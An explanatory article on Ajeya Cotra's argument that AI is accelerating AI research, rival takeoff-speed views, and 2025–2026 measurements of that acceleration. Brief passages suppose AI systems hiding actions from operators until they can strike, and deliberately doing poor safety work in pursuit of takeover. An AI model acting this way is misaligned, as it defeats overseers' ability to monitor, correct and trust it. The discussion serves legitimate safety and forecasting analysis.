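# Ajeya Cotra's "AIs accelerating AI research" and the feedback loop in AI development

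## What Cotra's post argued and what it assumed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI abilities caused by AI systems improving AI. In April 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AIs accelerating AI research*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the process could begin gradually, with researchers handing more of their work to each new generation of models, and that it might already have begun. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and most popular accounts since then have started it with a machine that already outdoes people at everything.

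When Cotra wrote the post in 2023, she was known for a 2020 report on when human-level AI might arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places that report in a tradition going back to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power such an AI would need and expected it to arrive when that much became available. Cotra started Planned Obsolescence with the journalist Kelsey Piper. At the launch, they explained that much of their thinking was in long technical reports or had not been written down, and that they wanted to reach readers beyond the specialist forums. The 2023 post is therefore short, with no model behind it and hardly any numbers. Cotra has since moved to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. When Rob Wiblin interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, she had recently come third of 413 participants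 in forecasting AI developments.

The blog's first post, Cotra's *What we're doing here*, introduced a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. She and Piper call this the obsolescence regime. People could not compete in business or war without AI systems, even if they wanted to keep the decisions for themselves.

### The terms of the argument

A model's ability depends on how much computing power ("compute") its developers use to train it and how well they use that compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second factor, and it is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. Researchers often call an improvement in algorithmic efficiency a compute multiplier, because a method that gets the same result from half the compute has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Effective compute, a common measure of overall capability,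 is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with three times the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has raised its effective compute sixfold.

Finding better methods takes both people and experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a full training run. As a result, two measures of "speed-up" can differ widely. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in some earlier period. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and analysis and five days of waiting for experiments to finish. An AI assistant that doubles the researcher's pace cuts the project from ten days to seven and a half. The labour uplift is 2, but the project finishes only 1.33 times as fast, and the supply of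 chips for training has not changed.

Takeoff speed, finally, is how quickly the world passes from AI that helps with some work to AI that far exceeds people.

### From Good's machine to a gradual loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument does not cover how to build the first one, which Good expected to require a better understanding of the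 human brain, human thought, or both.

Because the deduction starts from a finished ultraintelligent machine, it suggests a history in two phases. Cotra described this history in order to disagree with it. In the first phase, people do all the AI research, progress is steady, and people can roughly forecast it by extending past trends. Then they build an artificial superintelligence. In the second phase, that one system does all the research. Slow human researchers no longer delay progress, so years of it might fit into days or weeks.

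She thought this "too all-or-nothing". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. If such help makes researchers more productive, it also makes the next model easier to design and train. That model can do harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more to it, and it gives a larger boost to the model after that. If this cycle continues for long enough, with people handing over whatever they productively can, AI systems end up doing all the work of designing their successors. A research community made up entirely of AIs might then work faster than any human group could.

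Cotra's end state is close to Good's, though a footnote adds that the superintelligence might consist of several systems rather than one machine. In the two-phase picture, the acceleration starts when superintelligence arrives, but in Cotra's, less capable models could already have sped up AI research enormously by then, and possibly other sciences too.

Cotra's evidence that the loop had started was thin, and she presented it as such. Several machine-learning researchers she knew had begun to delegate simple tasks to language models and told her that this made them meaningfully more productive. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one of them put off coding and did other work until it came back. In a footnote to the anecdote, Cotra asked for more systematic data. Replying to the Planned Obsolescence post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader cited their own survey, in which about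 a hundred people working in IT estimated that AI tools let them code twice as fast, but warned against trusting the figure too far. Even taken at face value, the figure is the workers' own estimate of the labour uplift for coding, which is only one part of the job.

### What has to be true for the loop to run

Cotra stated several of her assumptions openly, some as conditions and some as guesses. Her whole argument depends on the assumption that delegated work speeds up AI research as a whole. She wrote that if what her acquaintances told her "holds true more broadly", researchers could produce the next generation more quickly.

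She also anticipated the objection that this was nothing new, since calculators, search engines and better programming languages had all made researchers more productive without setting off an explosion. She answered that language models could bring bigger and broader gains, and that the gains could keep growing with every jump in scale. That continued growth is the difference between a feedback loop and a one-off improvement. A better programming language helps its users write the next one, but it does not take over a growing share of their jobs. In 2023, the claim that gains could keep growing was a prediction about models that did not yet exist, and it could not be tested with the anecdotes, which concerned a single generation of models.

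Another condition is that the process goes through enough cycles "without hitting any fundamental blockers". Cotra did not say what a blocker might be. She thought the obsolescence regime would probably follow soon after AI systems had fully automated AI research. In a footnote, she guessed that this would take less than a year, but she gave no reasoning for the number.

The post does not mention experimental compute or diminishing returns, either of which could break the loop. Cotra described slow human researchers as the bottleneck, but a lab whose AI systems propose a hundred times as many experiments still has to run them on the chips it owns. Diminishing returns means that each further improvement tends to take more research effort than the last. If every generation of models doubles the pace of research, but the generation after it takes twice as much research to build, the interval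 between generations stays the same, so progress does not accelerate even though each generation helps build the next. One can read the phrase "fundamental blockers" as covering both problems, but they could weaken the loop from the first round rather than stop it at some later point.

Cotra also did not estimate how large the acceleration would be, or how much of it would come before full automation and how much after. She called this "a very complicated question" and referred readers to a report on takeoff speeds by her colleague Tom Davidson. The post argues that AI research would speed up gradually, where others had described a sudden jump, but it leaves open how fast the speedup would grow. A reader could accept the whole argument and still expect AI assistants to be only mildly helpful for decades.

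### Why forecasts should move earlier

Cotra's practical advice, based on Davidson's analysis, was that AI might reach major milestones sooner than people guess and pass them faster. Her example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. She thought that anyone who had predicted a date for that by assuming people would do all the research should make it earlier to account for help from AI systems. She said the same about the obsolescence regime, but gave no date for either.

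AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, a little over two years later, though Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence's predictions for 2026 that all of them had failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest. The early date alone doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible, because it could have other causes. In the first footnote of the 2023 post, Cotra observed that progress can be faster than past trends suggest even when people do all the research, because investors' money draws more people into the field. More money did come in. By the figures she used in January 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.5 billion in December 2025, up from between $4.5 billion and $6.4 billion a year earlier. To credit the loop with the medal, one would need to know how much longer the same researchers, with the same budgets, would have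 taken without AI assistance.

Cotra's own forecasting record doesn't test this cleanly either. In December 2024 she registered predictions for 2025, and she later found that she had expected too much on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In January 2026 she erred the other way, guessing that by the end of the year the best models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Within weeks she wrote in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence that this already felt "much too conservative". "Sooner than you'd guess" is advice for people who have left the feedback loop out of their forecasts, and she had included it. Her misses in both directions mostly show that forecasting surprises are a noisy signal.

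### Where the loop ends

The 2023 post describes the endpoint only loosely, as the time when AI systems have taken over all the work of designing better ones. By 2026 Cotra thought this might be a few years off, and she pointed out that when an event is that close, changing its definition can double or triple the predicted wait. She therefore began to define it with a thought experiment about firing people.

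In her January predictions, Cotra counted AI research and development as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admitted was fairly arbitrary. People would still set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, such as finding optimisation algorithms that learn from less data. Teams of thousands of AI agents would then pursue these goals by running dozens of experiments across hundreds of processors. She put the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10%. At the time of writing, she thought firing all the technical staff would more or less halt technical progress.

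She kept the 10% in the follow-up, although other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster AI progress than she does, had told her it was a bit high. She took it seriously because a job of many months mostly consists of shorter jobs, which human teams routinely divide among their members, whereas a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split. Agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others doing the pieces. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. AI research also requires judgement and creativity, in which models still looked worse than people. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than within one.

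In April 2026, Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* replaced the single threshold with a scale based on how much output a sector would lose if all the people disappeared. Throughout history the loss has been 100%, since even a combine harvester brings in nothing without someone to run it. Adequacy is the point at which the loss first falls below 100%, so machines can produce at least something on their own. Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. At supremacy, progress would speed up without people, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the machine. The January definition falls somewhere past parity.

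| Threshold | Condition | Cotra's guess for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no people, progress continues at some pace above zero | Within about two years of April 2026, and perhaps already past |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people | Early 2030 (median) |
| Full automation, as defined in January 2026 | Losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | 10% chance by the end of 2026 |
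| Supremacy | Losing the people would speed progress up | Within a year of parity |

The two losses can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farm yields would drop by well over 90% without modern machinery and by 100% without farmers. Similarly, AI agents could already help greatly with AI research while being unable to do it alone, which was Cotra's view of them in April 2026. One drawback of the scale is that nobody will run the experiment, because no company would hand its research to AIs that can barely do it. AIs could therefore reach and pass adequacy without anyone noticing.

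The median for parity comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which also gives Redwood's own, slightly later median of early 2031. Redwood defined parity more concretely, as the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone in the field than to go back to the AI of 2020. The choice of threshold made only a modest difference to its forecasts. Redwood gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a much stricter form of full automation, in which firing everyone would slow the pace by only about 5%.

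The spacing of Cotra's dates reflects the feedback loop she described in 2023. She allowed a couple of years to reach adequacy and another couple to reach parity. She wrote in the Planned Obsolescence post that at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, and that the resulting burst of progress would bring supremacy within another year. Here too, she leaves out experimental compute, although the millions of researchers would have to share whatever chips existed at the time.

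Cotra's scheme includes chips under AI production, meaning the factories, power plants and equipment makers that AI systems depend on. She applied the same three thresholds to production, giving six milestones in all. Her median for production parity was the middle of 2032, nearly two and a half years after her median for research parity. In 2023 she had guessed that less than a year would separate automated research from the obsolescence regime. Both estimates can still hold, because AI could be making all the important decisions before it can run a chip factory unaided. The gap between two medians also tends to exaggerate the expected wait, since each date has a long tail of late outcomes. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that beats the top experts in every field are about 3.5 years apart, but its median for the wait between them is about 1.75 years, provided parity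 comes before 2035. Still, the 2023 post covered the step from automated research to human obsolescence in a single footnote, and by 2026 Cotra had added robots, mines and semiconductor plants as intermediate steps.

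## Three views of how takeoff would go

Cotra's 2023 post left open how fast the feedback loop would run. People who agree that AI will help build better AI disagree about whether the result will be a sudden jump, a continuous climb lasting a few years, or slower progress held back by things AI cannot speed up.

### A jump past a threshold

The best-known case for a jump is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that improvement has so far come from sources that stay roughly the same while they work, as when natural selection improved brains and human brains improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would improve the source as well. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the returns from bonds. An investor who keeps a fixed sum in bonds collects returns at a steady rate, y = mt, but one who buys more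 bonds with the returns earns compound interest, dy/dt = my. With a whole chain of such processes feeding back into itself, he expected the AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for runaway growth. He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would follow exactly the law needed for the AI to improve at a pace people could follow.

One reader replied that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't rule out intermediate speeds. Something growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years, something growing 2% an hour doubles in a day and a half, and every speed in between also solves the equation. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't rule out a six-month takeoff without quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales are a narrow band among all the possible ones, just as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. That might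 be a fair way to bet if one knew nothing else, but one commenter pointed out that people will build the early versions over many years and the AI will rely on the human economy for parts, so it starts out tied to human speeds.

Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution, without relying on self-improvement. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans, and the two lines split only a few million years ago, yet humans are far more capable. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own. In 2008 he thought the comparison only lightly suggested that general intelligence has a threshold, but by 2021 it was one of his main pieces of evidence. He was then replying to *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected world output to double over some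 four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

He did not deny that a dangerous system would have precursors, but he thought their effects might be much smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power. Similarly, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the effect. Some thresholds would come from the AI's incentives. A system that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, but it might strike once it could hide all of them. Other thresholds would come from society. He noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so a better vaccine designer would barely affect growth.

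Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution did not select for useful work, whereas AI developers do, so their progress should be smoother. Yudkowsky thought this was a reason to expect a different curve, but one that might still include a jump, which makes his position hard to test in advance. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a laboratory uses an early AI to help build smaller ones, so Cotra's observation that researchers already delegate work to models doesn't count against his view. He and Cotra disagree about how much such systems would achieve before the most powerful one arrives.

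### Continuous but fast

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long Cotra's gradual loop would take. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. AI counts as able to do a job if it is intelligent enough, even if companies would still have to adapt it to that job and, for physical work such as plumbing, give it a body.

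Davidson began with the estimate in Cotra's 2020 report of the compute needed to train human-level AI, which had a median of about 10³⁵ operations using the algorithms of the time. The largest models of 2022 had used about 10²⁴. He had to guess how much of that gap lies between the 20% system and the 100% system. Differences in human brain size suggest less than a factor of ten, if a person of low ability could do a fifth of all jobs. But GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, and the improvement looked smaller than the one required. He settled on a range of one to nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four.

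AI crosses this gap through investment and research. Impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs. Davidson modelled this as a single "wake-up", after which spending grows as munitions spending does in wartime. He guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, which looked too late within months. Meanwhile, AI does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips.

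Davidson estimated how much partial automation helps using a standard tool from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function. It combines the effort put into different tasks, and its parameter ρ sets how far extra effort on one task can make up for a shortage on another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest input limits output. Davidson chose −0.5, based on the most similar cases in economics. A simplified version assumes that all tasks count equally, that AI does a share s of them in unlimited quantity, and that people put as much effort as before into each of the others. Research output can then rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s)². The limit is about 1.6 with a fifth of the tasks automated, 4 with half, and 100 with nine-tenths. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, and this particular limit disappears once AI can do every task.

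One of the framework's worked examples shows how large the late effect could be. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all the work, diminishing returns might have raised that a hundredfold, to 4 million. Training an AI takes far more compute than running a copy, so a developer using a tenth of its training hardware might run 100 million copies. Split evenly, the work would take each copy about two weeks, and the example allows about a month for the first doubling. Research doesn't divide evenly among 100 million workers, and the full model includes a penalty for that.

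Davidson ran the model many times with different values for its sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones. His central estimate was that going from the 20% system to the 100% system would take about three years, with the 100% system arriving around 2043. Clearly superhuman AI would follow one to twelve months later. The dates change a great deal with the inputs, but the acceleration is less sensitive to them. It disappears if extra researchers add almost nothing, if bottlenecks dominate completely, or under the model's "conservative" settings. In his September 2023 *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson said that software progress might speed up about tenfold once AI could fully automate AI research, but that bottlenecks such as diminishing returns might prevent this.

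A companion to Cotra's post, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, made the same case without the model. As Cotra and Piper summarised it in the notes to *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, a lab that trains an AI able to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, so a lab with 1,000 staff would have the equivalent of 100 million. If those AIs did AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

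On this view, the last year could be nearly as frightening as in Yudkowsky's version, but the years before it would be very different. Davidson ranked all AI systems on one scale, effective compute, and assumed that ability rises continuously along it. If a new algorithm suddenly made AI much more capable, as a few genetic changes did for our ancestors, the distance between the 20% and 100% systems on that scale would be no guide to the time between them. The framework can't be used to determine whether such an algorithm exists, because it assumes that progress won't depend on one.

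### Brakes on the loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that the work inside laboratories is too messy for the speedups in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI speeds up AI research 2-fold and eventually 100-fold or more. Models are good at fast trial and error against a narrow signal, such as a test score, but Lambert thought that much of the progress came from researchers exploring data, building intuitions and gambling on large training runs. While training a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find that optimising for a known target would not have produced.

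Lambert also expected limited compute to slow the feedback loop. Every leading laboratory is short of compute, and he doubted that managers would give billions of dollars' worth to "AI researchers in the datacenter" when they could use it for fairly certain gains in the next model. He suggested watching how companies divide their chips. If AI research were accelerating itself, they would prioritize research over serving customers, but he expected the share going to customers to grow.

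A reader who thinks a fast, software-only explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In the scenario, automating the engineering speeds up progress about fivefold, though the reader's own estimate was threefold. Larger speedups come only after AIs beat people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. *AI 2027* estimated that people working without AI help would need about five years to achieve that step. Lambert's points about data and intuition therefore mainly affect how long the step takes. His point about compute is harder to answer this way, because excellent researchers would need chips too.

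In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepted that AI is already helping to improve itself, but asked whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He calculated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns. He also found no runaway acceleration in measured progress, even though developers spend exponentially more to keep it up, and suggested that better AI might be needed just to maintain the present pace. Naam still expected progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

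In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that takeoff would be slowed by AI's need to learn many jobs by doing real work in organisations outside the laboratory. Gathering that experience takes time, and few people volunteer to be test subjects where mistakes have serious consequences. He expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies.

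Cotra asked what would happen if skills that AI learns easily, from games, code and simulations, carried over to messier jobs. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his speed limit. Cotra also thought he focused too much on how long it would take to replace the last human worker, and she was more worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear. Replacing the last worker will take a long time because the most cautious and heavily regulated employers will be the slowest to adopt AI, but harmful uses don't need regulators' approval. If companies apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, most of the effects on everyone else will come at the end, perhaps after only a few years and too quickly for governments to respond.

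Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if a look inside the companies showed AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He added that this transparency would itself help keep progress continuous for the outside world, because people could see it coming.

Cotra has a more general reply to arguments about bottlenecks. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said that people who expect slow change point to a century or more of roughly 2% annual growth, which electricity and computers never visibly raised. Those who expect fast change point to the thousands of years before that, when growth sped up many times. She said that the particular bottlenecks she looks into might keep growth below an extreme like 1,000% a year, but give no reason to think it couldn't exceed 2%, or even 10%. This answers people who reason from past growth rates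 better than it answers Naam, who was estimating the strength of the loop directly.

### Where the sides stood in late 2026

By November 2026, some of the people who disagreed had come to hold fairly similar views. Dwarkesh Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on his podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

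They differ mostly over the software-only version of the loop, in which AIs working with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data keep finding more efficient ways to use them, until a decade of progress fits into perhaps six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 and would probably be followed by a large acceleration. He expected weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear as progress accelerated. In late 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, close to the date Davidson's model gave in 2023, when Davidson made the case for a fast takeoff.

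A wider group had met in July 2025 at a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants broadly agreed that AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They did not agree on whether progress would speed up or level off. Behind their answers were four pictures of what automation does:

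| Picture | What happens as AI takes over research tasks |
|---|---|
| Explosion | A 20% productivity gain grows to 10 times, then 100 and 1,000, as each advance helps automate what remains |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the results are too small to keep the gains compounding |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks speed up greatly, but progress waits for those AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that need people |

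Davidson's central case belongs in the first row and Naam's in the second, while Lambert's fits best in the last two. People who hold one of these views can usually explain away evidence for another. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting slow progress saw a limit on the models' general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress saw poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, those expecting fast progress see it speeding up, while those expecting slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance, though participants still wanted much more of it.

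Workshop participants also disagreed about the question Cotra had debated with Narayanan. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field, or slow rounds of real-world experiments. If the second group is right, there will be a delay between automation inside the AI companies and large effects outside them, and governments could use that time.

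### Why a gradual start matters to Cotra

Cotra wants to use the early stages of the loop to make the later stages safer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she imagined society getting a clear warning that AI had almost fully automated research at the leading companies, with perhaps 12 months to go before superintelligence. She would then shift as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protection. AIs could work on keeping their successors honest and under control, find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them, speed up defences against pandemics, and help rival groups negotiate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their published safety plans.

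The plan needs a period in which AIs are good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Cotra said people must be able to see this period coming, and it must last at least six months or so by default. If Yudkowsky is right and a system goes from useful to overwhelming in days or weeks, there is no such period, and people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. A continuous takeoff doesn't guarantee a warning either, since a company could keep both its accelerating research and its best models secret. Cotra would therefore like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have a product to release. She would also like to know what share of their code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI systems.

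Cotra's biggest doubt is whether the companies would switch. They have made no commitments about how much labour they would move, and each would be under intense pressure to stay ahead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. A law requiring half the effort to go to safety would need inspectors who could judge what counts as safety work, and she thinks governments don't have them. An agreement among the companies to do the same would probably raise antitrust problems.

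The AIs might also do poor work on purpose. Wiblin suggested that this would mainly affect alignment research, the work of giving AIs the goals their developers intend. Cotra disagreed, because an AI with the goal of taking over would have just as much reason to do poor work on pandemic defences. People could check everything it produced, but that would slow the work down, and skipping the checks could give the AI the power to take over. She was still reasonably hopeful that people could get useful work out of early systems by using safeguards designed for untrusted AIs.

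The AIs might instead be brilliant at AI research and bad at everything else. Much technical safety research resembles ordinary AI research, so the AIs could probably help with it, but they might be much worse at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy. Developers could set the AIs to work on filling these gaps, though this would use up some of the time available. Cotra thought people should start stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment now because the stockpiles take so long to build.

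Even if all of this went well, she thought 12 months would be too short. Given a clear warning, she would vote to spread the transition from automated research to vastly superhuman AI over 10 or 20 years. She preferred gradual progress to a long pause because restarting after a pause could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities.

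## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

Cotra's plan for a safer transition depends on people noticing the feedback loop while it is still slow, so someone has to measure it. In 2023, her only evidence was that a few acquaintances said delegating work to AI made them faster. A randomised experiment in 2025 suggested the opposite.

METR ran that experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten who returned from the first study took 18% less time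 and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were dropping out of the sample. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put others off, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. A randomised trial needs people who will sometimes work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools improve, so the slowdown finding applies to the tools of early 2025.

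### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next compared a whole company's recent progress with its past progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from August to late October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

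METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. METR was very unsure of this estimate and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no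 change of pace before or after it, but he thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that reading out.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so some of the doubling was not real. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading.

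METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Progress can speed up without automation. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

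Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's own team partly disagreed about the findings, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

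Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's, although its public statements suggested a lower number. In a public report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the report's private version. In that version, Anthropic also said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

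The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

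### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. A day after the public report's release, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that if AI had roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

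Her calculation starts from the two parts of effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that growth in training compute normally supplies a share c of progress and carries on at its usual rate. To double the total, algorithmic efficiency must then improve x times as fast as before, where

c + (1 − c)x = 2.

If c is a third, x is 2.5, and if c is a half, x is 3. Cotra gave a range of 2.5 to 3, then widened it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

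Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. Doubling the pace therefore requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

She then adjusted for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress was steady. At double the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the company can't hire people much faster than before, so the uplift from AI must keep rising just to hold progress at the new rate. After several months of this, Cotra guessed, the labour uplift would need to be about 10, though she thought it could be substantially more or less.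 She meant that it was as if researchers could read, think and talk ten times as fast. This is a larger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had done a similar calculation in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he gave labour slightly more weight than experimental compute:

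research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Greenblatt attributed two-thirds of normal progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. On that split, doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3, ignoring diminishing returns. He was unsure of the exponents and thought values as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7 were somewhat plausible. The required uplift falls to about 3.7 with a labour exponent of 0.7 and rises to about 21 with 0.3. Cotra's figure of 10 is well within that range, but 5 and 20 also fall within it.

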